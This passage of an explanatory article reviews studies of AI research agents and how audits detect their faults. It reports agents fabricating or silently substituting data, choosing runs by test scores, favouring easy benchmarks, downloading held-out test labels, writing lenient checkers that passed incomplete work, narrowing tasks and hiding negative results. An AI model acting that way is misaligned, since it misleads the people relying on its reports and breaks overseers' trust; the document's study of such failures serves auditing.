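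Programmers write fallbacks like this for good reasons, such as checking that the rest of a program works before the data arrives. The fault is keeping the resulting score without disclosing the substitution in the paper. The reason Luo and colleagues found in Agent Laboratory's logs, faster training or prototyping, is consistent with an innocent motive. Shah has described the behavior more harshly. According to NDTV's *New Study Claims AI Agents May Be "Skilled" Researchers*, he told a research integrity conference in Vancouver that the agents fabricated results when experiments didn't go as expected, and that finding this took "a lot of sleuthing". The runs in the preprint support the narrower claim that the systems sometimes replaced the data without disclosing it, though the motive makes little difference to someone relying on the resulting paper.

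The developers of both systems replied that people should not publish the output unchecked. Samuel Schmidgall, who co-developed Agent Laboratory, called the core findings "worth taking seriously", and Jeff Clune of the AI Scientist project said his team does not advocate publishing the papers as they are.

A comparison in *DiscoveryAgent* suggests that The AI Scientist v2 replaces data partly by design. The DiscoveryAgent developers gave it the same variable-star data as the other systems, but it was built to find its own datasets and did not use theirs, so it often developed its methods on synthetic data. On a test set held outside the system, its classifier scored 63.4% in balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for each class), while every other system scored above 80%. In the earlier experiment, the system had also replaced the data but reported scores of 100%, because it scored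 its own work. The developers had connected the system to their data through their own adapter, which may have contributed to the problem.

Newer systems also change the task without disclosing it. In the Carnegie Mellon study *Into the Unknown*, nine agents running on models as recent as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 wrote 135 papers on open problems from US national laboratories. EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers* (2026) reported that 114 of the papers had integrity defects. According to Inc. Russia, the agents silently narrowed the task in 21 cases, and some papers gave figures that contradicted the agents' own logs. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 each produced two papers with results written in advance, which in code would appear as a typed number in place of a measurement. The count of 114 is rough because GPT-6 Astra judged the papers,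 and human scientists agreed with its verdicts on scientific quality only about two thirds of the time.

### Swapping the test scores

Post-hoc selection is a fault in how a system chooses between runs, so it leaves no trace in the experiment's code, and every run may be flawless. Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2 both use a language model to choose. Agent Laboratory's model scores each attempt from 0 to 1, and the system keeps the one with the highest score. The AI Scientist v2's model compares all the attempts together and picks the best.

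Luo and colleagues tested what these models respond to. They ran 20 research projects and took five attempts from each project's log, choosing attempts that ranked in the same order on the training, validation and test data. They then made a copy of each set with the order of the test scores reversed. Suppose the best attempt scored 90% on validation and 89% on test, and the worst scored 70% and 69%. In the copy, the best attempt has a test score of 69% and the worst has 89%, while their validation scores stay the same.

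The selecting model saw each version ten times, making 200 choices per condition. A model that ignored test scores, as it should, would choose the same attempts in both conditions.

| Rank on training and validation data | Agent Laboratory, original | Agent Laboratory, swapped | The AI Scientist v2, original | The AI Scientist v2, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
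| 2 | 8.0% | 20.5% | 8.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 9.5% | 11.0% | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| 4 | 3.0% | 15.0% | 2.5% | 15.0% |
| 5 (worst) | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

Both systems clearly used the test scores, but The AI Scientist v2 did so much more than Agent Laboratory. In the swapped trials, where the attempt with the worst training and validation results had the best test score, The AI Scientist v2 chose that attempt 49% of the time and Agent Laboratory 10%. Agent Laboratory still most often chose the attempt that was best on training and validation data.

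Caution could account for part of Agent Laboratory's drop from 78.5% to 43.5%. An attempt with 90% on validation and 69% on test looks broken, and a careful researcher might set it aside until she understood why. But caution doesn't explain why The AI Scientist v2 so often preferred an attempt with 70% on validation and 89% on test, which looks just as broken.

The reported p-values, below 10⁻¹⁰ for Agent Laboratory and 10⁻³⁰ for The AI Scientist v2, are calculated as if the 200 choices were independent. The choices were ten repeats on each of 20 projects, so the evidence is weaker than the p-values indicate. The shift for The AI Scientist v2 is so large that this makes little difference.

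The swap shows that test scores influence which attempt is chosen, but not how much this distorts the results of a typical paper. In the original condition, validation and test scores ranked the attempts in the same order, so choosing by either would have led to the same attempt. Choosing by test score distorts results when several attempts are about equally good and one gets the highest test score by luck.

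This kind of selection is hard to see from the paper alone. An attentive reader would worry about a score of 70% on validation and 89% on test, but in ordinary runs the gap is a few points at most, and the paper may leave out the validation score. To detect the selection, an auditor needs the scores of all attempts and the material that the model that chose among them was given. That material may be in the trace or in the source code of the AI scientist system, but it won't be in the experiment's own code. Even with code and logs, the auditor model in the previous section missed a third of these cases.

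### The best of twenty tries

The size of the distortion from luck is easy to estimate. Suppose a system tries 20 versions of a classifier, all of which would be right 70% of the time on new data, and tests each on 1,000 examples. The scores will differ by chance, with a standard deviation of

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 1000) ≈ 0.0145, or 1.45 percentage points

The highest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. The best version will therefore score about

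70% + 1.87 × 1.45 points ≈ 72.7%

So the system reports a gain of 2.7 points when nothing has improved. The inflation depends much more on the size of the test set than on the number of tries:

| Independent tries | 100 test examples | 1,000 test examples | 10,000 test examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.3 points | 1.7 points | 0.5 points |
| 20 | 8.6 points | 2.7 points | 0.9 points |
| 100 | 11.5 points | 3.6 points | 1.1 points |

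Undisclosed trimming of a test set is worse than it looks because it increases the inflation from selective reporting. If a system picks the best of 20 tries, cutting its test set from 10,000 examples to 100 to save time raises the expected inflation in its score from under one point to more than eight.

The calculation assumes that the tries are independent, but they rarely are, because versions of one program tested on the same examples tend to get the same ones wrong. If every pair of scores has a correlation of ρ, the inflation is multiplied by √(1 − ρ), because luck that all the versions share doesn't affect which one scores highest. A correlation of 0.5 reduces the inflation from 2.7 points to 1.9, and a correlation of 0.9 reduces it to about 0.9. Twenty runs that differ only in a minor setting may therefore inflate the best score less than five that use very different methods.

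It also assumes that all the versions are equally good. If they differ, the highest score partly reflects a better method. If the true accuracies have a standard deviation of 3 points, the winner scores about 6.2 points above the average version, but only 1.2 of those points are luck. Choosing by test score is still wrong, though the winner is probably a good choice.

None of this would be visible in the paper. An ordinary significance test of 72.7% on 1,000 examples against a fixed baseline of 70% gives a one-sided p-value of about 0.03, which many readers would accept. At most, a reader could notice that the paper doesn't give the number of attempts. With the full log, an auditor can count the attempts and measure the spread of their test scores. If the spread is about 1.45 points, luck alone could explain the winning score. The auditor can also find the attempt with the best validation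 score and use its test score as an unbiased estimate, as long as nobody used the test data along the way.

### Test data from the internet

The leakage trap worked because Luo and colleagues had made up the data and kept the clean labels. Most benchmarks are public, and an agent with internet access can download the answers. Two agents did this in the protein experiment of *DiscoveryAgent*.

The task was to predict how changes to a protein's amino acids affect its function. The data came from ProteinGym, a public collection of laboratory measurements. The developers gave each agent 555,501 measured variants from 217 laboratory experiments for training and kept 140,810 others for the final test. They kept the test measurements out of the agents' workspace, but these were still on the internet.

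In the case described in the previous section, an audit agent traced some stored predictions back to held-out data that DiscoveryAgent had downloaded. DiscoveryAgent saves its state after every step, so the developers could resume from the end of round 5. They blocked the web addresses of known ProteinGym results and restricted the agent's access to files outside its workspace. Later audits found no further access to test data in the rest of that run or in a second run that a scientist had steered. An audit that finds nothing is weaker evidence than one that finds a download, so the new barriers matter as much as the clean audits.

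If a paper based on the contaminated run had mentioned stored predictions, a careful reviewer might have asked who computed them and from what data. But the final, clean version also combines scores from existing protein models, and scores that an agent computed can look much the same in a methods section as scores that it downloaded. A high ranking would not have helped the reviewer much either, because the clean autonomous run came third among 113 methods.

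Kosmos, the other agent, retrieved benchmark labels and scores from the internet during its run, and the developers excluded it from the protein comparison. They had used Kosmos through its company's website, where they had less control over what it could access. Whether readers could have detected the leak from a paper depends on how the agent used the labels. The second-best method in the comparison had a median rank correlation of 0.55 with the laboratory measurements, so anyone who knew the field would have caught an agent that copied the answers and reported 0.95. An agent that used the labels only to tune its model might have reported 0.58, which would have looked good but believable.

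A log of opened files can catch some of these leaks. *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery* (2025) describes a test in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote programs under two prompts. One gave ordinary instructions, and the other rewarded only validation accuracy and told the model to load any validation or test data it could find. A monitor watched the operating system for successful attempts to open the validation file, and it recorded none when the file was isolated from the program. But when the researchers switched to a public dataset about wine, a program could rebuild the validation labels without opening the file by calling `load_wine`, a function in a standard software library. The file log would miss this leak, so the researchers also searched the code for such calls.

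Downloads need their own record so that an auditor can trace a suspicious item to its source. *DataMaster* (2026) describes an agent that searches the web for training data and logs the address, the time and a digital fingerprint of the content of each item it collects. It also blocks known benchmark pages and discards items whose fingerprint matches a test example. The developers checked 7,479 collected items against GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. They found no exact or near copies, and at most about 1% of short word sequences overlapped. But text matching is much better at finding copied questions than at finding pages that explain the answer in other words.

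## Can an audit detect badly chosen benchmarks and metrics?

A benchmark is a shared dataset on which researchers compare methods, usually with a record of the best earlier scores. A metric is the formula that turns a method's answers into a score. A paper can use the wrong benchmark or metric even when its code is correct and its test data stayed separate. Audits can catch some of these choices, but they raise many false alarms. This is because calling a choice wrong often means only that a good expert would have chosen differently.

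Some benchmarks and metrics are badly chosen because they don't fit the paper's question. Suppose 90% of the complaints in the invented example were about billing. A classifier that always answered "billing" would be 90% accurate without sorting anything, so accuracy would be a poor metric. One-sentence complaints would be a poor benchmark if the company mostly received long letters.

A benchmark or metric can also be a bad choice because someone picked it to make the method look good. A researcher might compute accuracy, balanced accuracy and F1, then report only the one that improved. All three may be defensible, but choosing among them after seeing the results inflates the reported gain, just as reporting only the best of several runs does.

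A system may choose a benchmark badly without gaining from it, for example by taking an unsuitable one because it came first in a list. An auditor needs the research question, the metric's formula and some knowledge of the alternatives to recognize a poor choice, and much of this is in the paper. Showing that the system chose in its own favor requires knowing which options it had and which scores it had seen when it chose, and papers rarely include either.

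### Choosing four datasets out of twenty

Luo and colleagues tested whether AI scientist systems prefer easy benchmarks. They made 20 versions of their symbol-sorting task, each harder than the last because it had a more complex rule, longer rows or more kinds of symbol. They gave the datasets random five-letter names and shuffled the list for every run. Next to each name they showed a previous best accuracy, which they had set lower for harder datasets. Each system had to choose four datasets to test its method on.

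The researchers ran each system 1,000 times with the earlier scores and 1,000 times without them. They stopped Agent Laboratory after it had prepared its data, because a pilot study had shown that the system did not change its benchmarks after that point. From The AI Scientist v2 they collected only research ideas. The percentages below exclude runs that never stated a choice, which leaves 945 and 927 runs of Agent Laboratory and 350 and 308 ideas from The AI Scientist v2.

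Agent Laboratory chose the first four datasets on the list in 82.4% of its selections, and in 79.6% when the researchers hid the earlier scores. There are 4,845 ways to choose four datasets from 20, so a system choosing at random would almost never pick the first four.

The shuffling made this habit neutral on average, since the first four datasets were as likely to be hard as easy. It is still a bad way to choose benchmarks for a single paper, because in about one shuffled list in ten, the first four include none of the eight hardest datasets. Real lists are also not ordered at random. If a user or a search engine puts popular or easy datasets at the top, a system with this habit will choose those.

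The AI Scientist v2 responded to the scores instead:

| Difficulty of chosen datasets | Earlier scores shown | Earlier scores hidden | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 47.1% | 18.0% | +29.1 |
| Moderate | 16.4% | 17.9% | −1.5 |
| Standard | 11.5% | 22.6% | −11.1 |
| Hard | 9.0% | 18.2% | −9.2 |
| Extreme | 15.9% | 23.3% | −7.4 |

These are probably shares of individual datasets, because they don't correspond to whole numbers of ideas. If so, the average idea took nearly two of its four datasets from the easiest tier when the scores were visible. This preference for easy datasets was far too strong to be chance (p < 10⁻³⁰). Without the scores, the choices were close to even (p = 0.31), as expected, because random names carry no information about difficulty.

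The experiment gives only weak evidence that the system aimed for flattering results. An easy dataset raises a method's accuracy but leaves less room to improve on earlier work. If the best earlier score is 95%, a new method can beat it by at most five points. The instructions asked for improvements over the earlier scores, and the hard datasets had more room for them.

The instructions also required the systems to justify their benchmarks by how they "align with your algorithm's strengths". A system that obeys this will choose benchmarks that favor its own method because the user told it to. The same instructions called for a method that works across different rules, lengths and vocabularies, which requires testing at a range of difficulties. The AI Scientist v2's benchmarks served that goal badly, whatever the reason for choosing them.

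The preprint also states that the systems avoid benchmarks on which their own methods do well. The experiment could not have tested this, because the researchers stopped both systems before any method had a score. The results are good evidence that the systems made poor choices, but they don't show why.

About two thirds of the ideas from The AI Scientist v2 stated no benchmark, although the prompt had asked the system to choose one. Luo and colleagues found that the system sometimes made up a dataset when the idea file didn't specify one. An auditor who finds such a gap in the plan should check which data the code loads.

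### Two fair metrics that disagree

Researchers can nearly always defend their choice of metric. Squared error, for example, penalizes large mistakes more heavily than absolute error does, which is right for some problems and wrong for others. To remove this excuse, Luo and colleagues invented two metrics for the symbol task and gave the systems no good reason to prefer either:

shape-weighted accuracy = Σ sᵢcᵢ / Σ sᵢ

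color-weighted accuracy = Σ kᵢcᵢ / Σ kᵢ

Here sᵢ is the number of different shapes in row i and kᵢ is the number of different colors, both from 1 to 4, and cᵢ is 1 if the classifier labels the row correctly and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a test set has two rows. The first has four shapes and one color, and the classifier gets it right. The second has one shape and four colors, and the classifier gets it wrong. The classifier's shape-weighted accuracy is 4/5, or 80%, and its color-weighted accuracy is 1/5, or 20%.

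On clean data the two metrics nearly always agree, and a simple baseline classifier scored about 95.2% on both. The researchers then flipped test labels to make the metrics differ. In one setting they flipped labels only on rows with all four shapes, which count most towards shape-weighted accuracy, and the baseline scored 68.0% by shape and 71.5% by color. In the other they flipped labels only on rows with all four colors, and the baseline scored 66.6% by shape and 61.6% by color. A system could make its results look better by leaving out the lower score.

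Each system did ten runs for every combination of label noise and listing order. The table shows how many runs reported each metric.

| First in the list | Higher-scoring metric | Agent Laboratory | The AI Scientist v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | Color | Shape only: 10 | Shape only: 2, both: 5, neither: 3 |
| Shape | Shape | Shape only: 10 | Both: 4, neither: 6 |
| Color | Color | Both: 10 | Both: 6, neither: 4 |
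| Color | Shape | Shape only: 3, both: 7 | Both: 7, neither: 3 |

The order in which the metrics were listed largely determined which ones Agent Laboratory reported. When shape-weighted accuracy came first, the system reported only that metric in all 20 runs, including the ten in which it gave the less favorable result. When color-weighted accuracy came first, the system reported both metrics in 17 of 20 runs. It is unclear why the system reported one metric under the first order but usually reported both under the second.

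Only the three "shape only" runs in the last row look like favorable selection. The difference between three runs in ten and none in the row above could easily be due to chance (p ≈ 0.21 by Fisher's exact test). Ten runs per condition is also too few to rule out a rare behavior. A system that left out the lower metric in 5% of runs would have about a 13% chance of never doing so in 40 runs.

The order made less difference for The AI Scientist v2, whose main problem was substituting other metrics. In 16 of its 40 runs, it reported neither metric and used something else, such as F1, training loss or a measure of its own. Using training loss is a clear error, because it doesn't measure performance on new data. F1 is easier to defend, because the prompt's wording, "evaluation metrics like" the two weighted accuracies, seems to allow others, though the prompt also required test results on the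 metrics provided.

Luo and colleagues concluded that the systems made unexplained choices and found no evidence of deliberate misuse. That is a fair reading, but they don't compare the substitute metrics with the ones the systems left out. The substitutes may have made the method look better in some runs and worse in others.

### Newer agents and a hidden target

Both systems are from early 2025, and a much larger study of newer agents seems to show the same problem. Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, turned 100 published papers into research tasks. Eight combinations of language model and agent software, including ones with Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, each attempted every task. A judge built on Claude Opus 5 then searched the full records of all 800 runs for problems, and a second pass sorted these problems into 45 kinds of failure.

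One kind is "metric misalignment", meaning a metric that doesn't reflect the research objective. The judge found it in 545 of the 800 runs (68.1%), and the rate was between 64% and 74% for every combination. The paper describes this failure as replacing the metric the task requires with one the agent can hit.

The paper also gives a figure of 33.5%, which is easy to confuse with this one. It is the share of the 12,712 failures the judge recorded that fall into a group of 13 kinds, including overclaiming and circular tests. Metric misalignment alone makes up 4.3% of the recorded failures.

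The word "requires" is misleading for most of these tasks. In 70 of the 100, the agents received some background and an open question, and they had to work out what to measure because the researchers withheld the quantity that the original paper had measured. The other 30 tasks had an explicit target but account for only 240 runs, so at least 305 of the 545 cases came from the open tasks.

In the paper's own example, the withheld quantity was root-mean-square error, a measure of how far predictions are from the truth. Claude Sonnet 5 instead measured how the adoption of digital technology differed between small British firms of different sizes. GLM-5.2, a model from another company, got the same task and also studied technology adoption without measuring prediction error. It is hard to tell from these results whether the agents avoided a hard metric in favor of an easier one or had no way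 of knowing what the researchers wanted. The second explanation becomes more likely for this task because two unrelated models went wrong in the same way.

The judging procedure probably raised the count too. The judge had instructions to describe 25 to 40 problems in a typical run, and an automatic check required at least three about planning. Only six of the 45 kinds of failure concern planning, and metric misalignment is one of them, so a judge that must report three planning problems will often report one with the metric. Fei and colleagues compared the judge with human experts on 50 runs and found good agreement overall, but they don't report agreement on metric misalignment separately.

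The 68.1% is therefore a poor estimate of how often agents swap a required metric for an easier one. It is better evidence that newer agents, when left to decide what to measure, often choose differently from the original scientists. Some of those choices were surely bad, but others may have been reasonable answers to a vague question.

### What a trace adds

A trace can show which options the system saw, in what order, when it chose and what reason it gave. A paper that reports four datasets may not mention that there were 16 others. With the trace, an auditor can see what the system passed over and ask whether the omissions matter.

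The timing of a choice is the best evidence of its motive. When shape-weighted accuracy came first in the list, the traces showed that Agent Laboratory chose it during planning, before it had any test scores, so it can't have picked the metric for its result. Without the traces, an auditor who saw only the runs in which that metric also gave the higher score might well have suspected cherry-picking.

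Fei and colleagues describe a run in which an agent using Qwen3.7-max changed its metric after the result contradicted its hypothesis. The agent was simulating how people and AI could share the work of processing archives. It said the original metric was flawed because AI working alone won trivially by being 8.5 times faster, and it began a second simulation with a new metric. That simulation was too slow, and the run ended with no result to deliver.

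If the second simulation had finished, the paper might have mentioned only the new metric, and a reader would have had no reason to ask about an old one. The auditor can see the sequence of events in the trace but can't tell from it whether the change was wrong. The agent's objection sounds reasonable, because a metric that mostly measures speed is a poor guide to the quality of archive work. A good researcher might also have changed the metric, but would have reported both results.

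An auditor who has a classifier's saved predictions for every test row can calculate a missing metric in seconds, without training anything. If the method beats the baseline on both the reported metric and the missing one, the omission hardly matters. Checking an omitted benchmark takes more work, because someone has to train and test the method on new data.

### Why sound choices still get flagged

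The auditor model that Luo and colleagues tested raised more false alarms about benchmark choice than about any other fault when it was given the paper, code and logs. It wrongly flagged 42% of sound projects for benchmark choice, compared with 29% for metric misuse. It also caught 87% of the badly chosen benchmarks. At these rates, if one paper in ten had a badly chosen benchmark, fewer than one in five flags would be correct.

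The rules in the model's prompt may explain some of the false alarms. One rule told the model to check whether the system had chosen the easiest benchmarks on the list. A random choice of four from 20 includes at least one of the four easiest 62% of the time, so the model could find something suspicious in most fair selections. Another rule had it check whether the system had ignored harder or more standard benchmarks without justification. Agent Laboratory usually took the benchmarks that came first, so it may have had no good justification even when the selection was balanced.

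Some of the false alarms may also be disagreements about what counts as an inappropriate selection. Luo and colleagues labelled the projects by hand but don't specify in the preprint how many easy datasets make a selection inappropriate. The criterion for data leakage is much clearer, because test rows are either in the training data or not, and the model raised about half as many false alarms there.

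More records from the run won't remove this difficulty, because an auditor has to know something about complaints to decide whether one-sentence complaints can stand in for long letters. Some of the other evidence is in the paper, which may be why the model, when given only the paper, did slightly better on benchmark choice than on the other faults.

### Why the stated reason is weak evidence

The reason an agent gives in its trace for a choice may not be the real one. In a related result, Zhang and Li (2026) prove in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* that no evaluator can tell from the record of a single run on the original data whether an agent's answer came from that data. For any such record, one can construct two agents that produce the same steps and answer but would respond differently if the data changed. Their records are identical, so the evaluator has to give both agents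 the same verdict.

The same argument applies to benchmarks. Two agents might choose the same four datasets, write that these cover a range of difficulty, and leave traces that match word for word, even though only one of them would have chosen those datasets without seeing the earlier scores.

Luo and colleagues got around this by hiding the earlier scores, reordering the metrics and observing what the systems chose. An auditor with access to the same system could do this for a submitted paper. It would take much less computing than repeating the research, because the choice usually comes before any training. If the system picks the same benchmarks when the scores are hidden and the list is reordered, neither the scores nor the order explains its choice. If it keeps picking whatever is at the top of the list, the explanation in the trace is probably worthless. But repeated trials only measure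 the system's habits, so they can show that a motive is likely in a particular paper but can't prove it.

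## What do agent traces show about failed and ignored experiments?

A trace usually includes experiments that the paper leaves out. Some crashed, some never ran, and some gave results that contradict the conclusion. An omission is a fault if knowing about the experiment would make a reader trust the conclusion less, so leaving out a crash caused by a typo is harmless.

### Experiments that never ran

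Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, describe a run in which the agent's own check passed an incomplete set of experiments. This is the Carnegie Mellon study mentioned earlier, in which nine agents each wrote follow-ups to 15 science papers. An agent using Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of functions, called kernels, at two values of a setting, 6 and 7. The program that launched the experiments listed these families only at 7. The agent then wrote a checker that took its list of expected runs from the launcher. In simplified, invented code, it worked like this:

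```
expected = launcher.runs            # 41 runs
done = [r for r in expected if has_output(r)]
print(len(done), "/", len(expected))
```

The checker reported "41/41" and no missing outputs, although four planned runs had never started. The agent kept relying on the checker in later reviews. A checker that took its list of runs from the original plan would have found the missing ones.

The paper could contain at most a hint of this fault, such as a results table that shows these kernels at only one setting. Someone reading the code might also miss it, because the launcher and the checker are consistent with each other. The evidence is in the part of the trace where the agent made its plan.

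Lee and colleagues read 64 traces by hand and found overly lenient checks in 58 of them. In 34, the agent recognized that it had not met a requirement and carried on without fixing the problem. In 21, it reduced the assigned work without permission. These are probably the 21 narrowed tasks in the press account cited earlier, which would make that count out of 64, not 135. Time pressure doesn't explain the shortcuts, because the agents had no time limit and the researchers restarted them up to five times to review and improve their work.

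The sample may leave out two of the best agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. The paper says that the 64 traces came from 105 submissions by all nine agents, but nine agents with 15 papers each would have produced 135. Seven agents would have produced 105, and one of the paper's lists of models includes only the other seven. If the researchers drew the sample before adding these two, the newest agents could behave better than the counts suggest.

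Papers can also describe a check that never took place. Fei and colleagues found an example in a report that an agent using DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote about two historical texts on heredity. The report described a robustness check in which the agent had catalogued 30 statements in one text and 14 in the other. The code contained no such catalog, only 21 features that the agent had scored itself. The report also said that the agent had coded both texts in full, although its downloads had been cut short. Readers could not detect either fault from the report alone, and 30 and 14 are plausible counts for such a check.

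### Experiments that crashed

A crash does little harm if the agent finds the cause and runs the experiment again. In the 800 runs that Fei and colleagues studied, engineering problems made up only 7.9% of the recorded failures. In the more serious cases, the agent misunderstood the crash and changed its research because of it.

An agent using GLM-5.2 tried a strong existing model for restoring damaged images. The model took 73 seconds on one image and then hung. The agent concluded that models of this type were broken or too slow on its graphics hardware, and it delivered a weaker model that scored below the best published result. Elsewhere in the log, it had identified the real cause as leftover processes from runs it had stopped. If a paper repeated the hardware explanation, the explanation would look like an honestly reported limitation, and readers would have no reason to doubt it.

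An auditor who checks only a run's status file can mistake a failed run for a completed one. An agent using Claude Sonnet 5 started training a model on heart ultrasound data, then ended its session expecting the system to wake it later. The system shut everything down instead. The training log was empty and the agent submitted no predictions, but the status file recorded "success" because the software container had closed without an error.

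Other agents disclose the failure but draw too strong a conclusion from it. One was supposed to test a method for helping robots grasp objects. It shrank the images from 4056 × 3040 pixels to 64 × 64 and cut training from 139 passes over the data to 12. Its version never succeeded, while the original paper reported success rates of 82–91%. The agent listed these cuts as reasons for the gap, yet still concluded that the experiment had falsified the hypothesis in its strong form. A careful reader could reject that conclusion using the agent's own account.

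### Negative results that disappear

Fei and colleagues also measured how often agents bury bad news, using the Claude Opus 5 judge and the 45 kinds of failure described in the previous section. Claims without support in the run's own files made up 31.0% of recorded failures, and shallow reasoning and failure to change course another 27.6%. Most of the others were integrity problems. The kinds most relevant to failed and ignored experiments are these:

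| Failure | Runs, out of 800 | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Found a severe flaw in self-review but didn't fix it | 660 | 82.5% |
| Exaggerated findings while concealing negative results or failed attempts | 625 | 78.1% |
| Left out a limitation that invalidates the findings | 498 | 62.2% |
| Noted contrary evidence but ignored it in the conclusion | 486 | 60.8% |
| Made claims that no code or log supports | 484 | 60.5% |
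| Invented metrics, tables or charts | 125 | 15.6% |

Three experts labelled 50 of the traces to test whether people could apply these categories consistently. They revised the definitions over five rounds and reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.85. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 0 when raters agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa between the judge and the experts was 0.75 for individual kinds of failure. The judge found 80.7% of the failures the experts labelled, and 85.4% of its own labels were correct.

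The agreement is good, but the rates in the table are still probably too high because the judge had a quota of three planning problems and similar quotas for writing and self-review. Only four of the 45 kinds of failure concern writing, yet the judge flagged an average of 2.4 of them per run. The judge was also specifically instructed to flag any flaw that the agent had named without correcting, which is the most common failure in the table.

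The individual cases are more convincing than the rates. An agent using DeepSeek-V4-Pro tested whether models could detect slipping in simulated sensor data. Accuracy reached 100% in the first version of the experiment. The agent later made the simulated slips much fainter, then reported that no model exceeded 85% and that its hypothesis was refuted. In its discussion section, the agent asks whether the simulated data might be harder than real data but dismisses the idea, even though the 100% result in the trace should have settled the question.

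An agent using Claude Opus 4.8 compared two versions of a chemical model and reported a "robust" energy difference of 2.0 kcal/mol in one and exactly zero in the other. Its stated conclusion left out three caveats that it had recorded in the review notes saved with its results: the way it set up the calculation guaranteed the zero, individual energies varied by about 9 kcal/mol, and one repetition gave the wrong sign.

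In another run, the agent did disclose its doubts in the paper. It was forecasting how much energy a building's heating and cooling would need, and its simple model had a 22.4% lower error than a neural network. But the network had barely learned anything, explaining 7.6% of the variation in the data when the agent expected more than 60%. The agent called the main finding "uninterpretable" in its review section but opened the abstract with the 22.4% figure, so someone who read only the abstract would take away a claim that the agent had already abandoned.

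### Contrary evidence that changes nothing

*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) examines how agents respond to evidence during a run. It covers more than 25,000 runs in eight scientific domains, including molecular simulation, chemical analysis and the wiring of hidden circuits. The agents used GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or GPT-OSS-120B, models from 2024 and 2025. Most tasks ended in an answer or a file, so there were no papers to compare with the traces.

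The rates of ignored evidence come from a sample of 626 traces, all from agents that write out their reasoning between tool calls. Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled the steps in each trace as hypotheses, tests, evidence, judgments and so on, then linked them, for example from a test to the evidence it produced. The researchers defined each reasoning fault as a pattern in the resulting graph. For example, they defined an untested claim as a hypothesis with no link to any test.

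In one example trace, an agent using Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to identify a molecule from its spectra. One of these was the hydrogen NMR spectrum, in which the size of each peak shows how many hydrogen atoms produce it.

1. The agent proposed an ester with an isopropyl group, which has six matching hydrogen atoms. The labelling model marked this as a hypothesis.
2. The agent simulated the spectrum of this molecule, which counts as a test. The simulation gave a peak at 1.46 for six hydrogen atoms, but the closest measured peak, at 1.43, came from only three.
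3. The agent noticed the mismatch and wrote, "So this isn't isopropyl ester." This is a judgment, and the labelling model linked it to the hypothesis as a contradiction.
4. The agent looked up the molecule's formula but proposed no alternative.
5. In its final answer, the agent wrote that simulations "are approximations and can have errors", listed four observations that fitted, and submitted the isopropyl ester anyway.

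Simulation error is a poor excuse here, because a simulation can easily misplace a peak, but the number of hydrogen atoms follows directly from the structure. The final answer hints at the problem by mentioning simulation errors, but only the earlier part of the trace shows that the agent flatly rejected its own answer.

This pattern, a contradiction that the agent never resolves, appeared in 23% of the traces from Claude Sonnet 4.5. Other patterns were more common:

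| Pattern in the trace | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-OSS-120B | All traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collected evidence and never used it | 81% | 77% | 35% | 68% |
| Stated a hypothesis and never tested it | 48% | 44% | 72% | 53% |
| Never revised a hypothesis | 57% | 78% | 82% | 71% |
| Revised a hypothesis after contrary evidence | 41% | 21% | 13% | 26% |

The 68% is the share of traces in which an agent ignored evidence at least once, not the share of evidence that agents ignored. Suppose an agent leaves each piece of evidence unused 5% of the time. With five pieces, the chance of at least one unused piece is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%, and with 20 pieces it is 64%. Agents that investigate more thoroughly will therefore tend to look worse on this measure. This may be why Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best-performing model, had the highest rate in the first row.

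The labelling probably also raises the rates. The model was instructed to leave out links it was uncertain about, and it worked on short stretches of the trace, so it could miss cases where the agent used evidence much later. Each missed link can make evidence look ignored or a hypothesis look untested.

Three experts checked the labels in 25 traces and agreed with one another 92.6% of the time, but their average kappa was only 0.067. Kappa was low despite the high agreement because the experts approved nearly everything. Two people who each approved 96% of the labels at random would agree about 92% of the time. The experts found few errors and rarely agreed on which labels were wrong. From the description, they seem to have judged only the links that the model had added. If so, their approval is weak evidence about how many links it missed.

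Never revising a hypothesis isn't always a fault either, since the first one may be right. Agents also sometimes revise a belief without recording the change. An agent using GPT-4o apparently did this in a trace that Ríos-García and colleagues present as an example of fixed beliefs. It mistook a folder for a file, and its simulation failed. By the time of the last error shown, its script pointed to a file inside that folder, although they write that the agent never revised its belief.

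### Are newer agents more honest?

*MLR-Bench* (2025) gave an early estimate of how often agents produce unusable results. It has 201 research tasks taken from workshops at three major machine-learning conferences, and its agent works through them from idea to paper. The coding agents produced fabricated or invalidated results in about 80% of cases. This figure combines invented numbers with real numbers from broken experiments, which are very different problems, and the second may not be misconduct.

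At first sight, nothing has improved since then. In the study by Lee and colleagues, 114 of 135 papers failed the integrity check, or 84%. But a paper failed if it broke any one of many conditions, and the results varied greatly between agents:

| Agent (15 papers each) | Failed the integrity check | Numbers contradict the records | Claimed work that wasn't done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 15 | 12 | 9 |
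| Claude Opus 5 | 15 | 14 | 11 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15 | 13 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11 | 5 | 2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 | 3 | 4 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 15 | 13 | 9 |
| Kimi K3 | 15 | 14 | 12 |
| GLM-5.3 | 15 | 11 | 11 |

GPT-6 Astra also judged the papers, so its own result deserves some suspicion. A model may miss the kinds of mistakes it makes itself. But this wouldn't easily explain the improvement from Claude Opus 5 to Opus 5.5, because those models come from another company.

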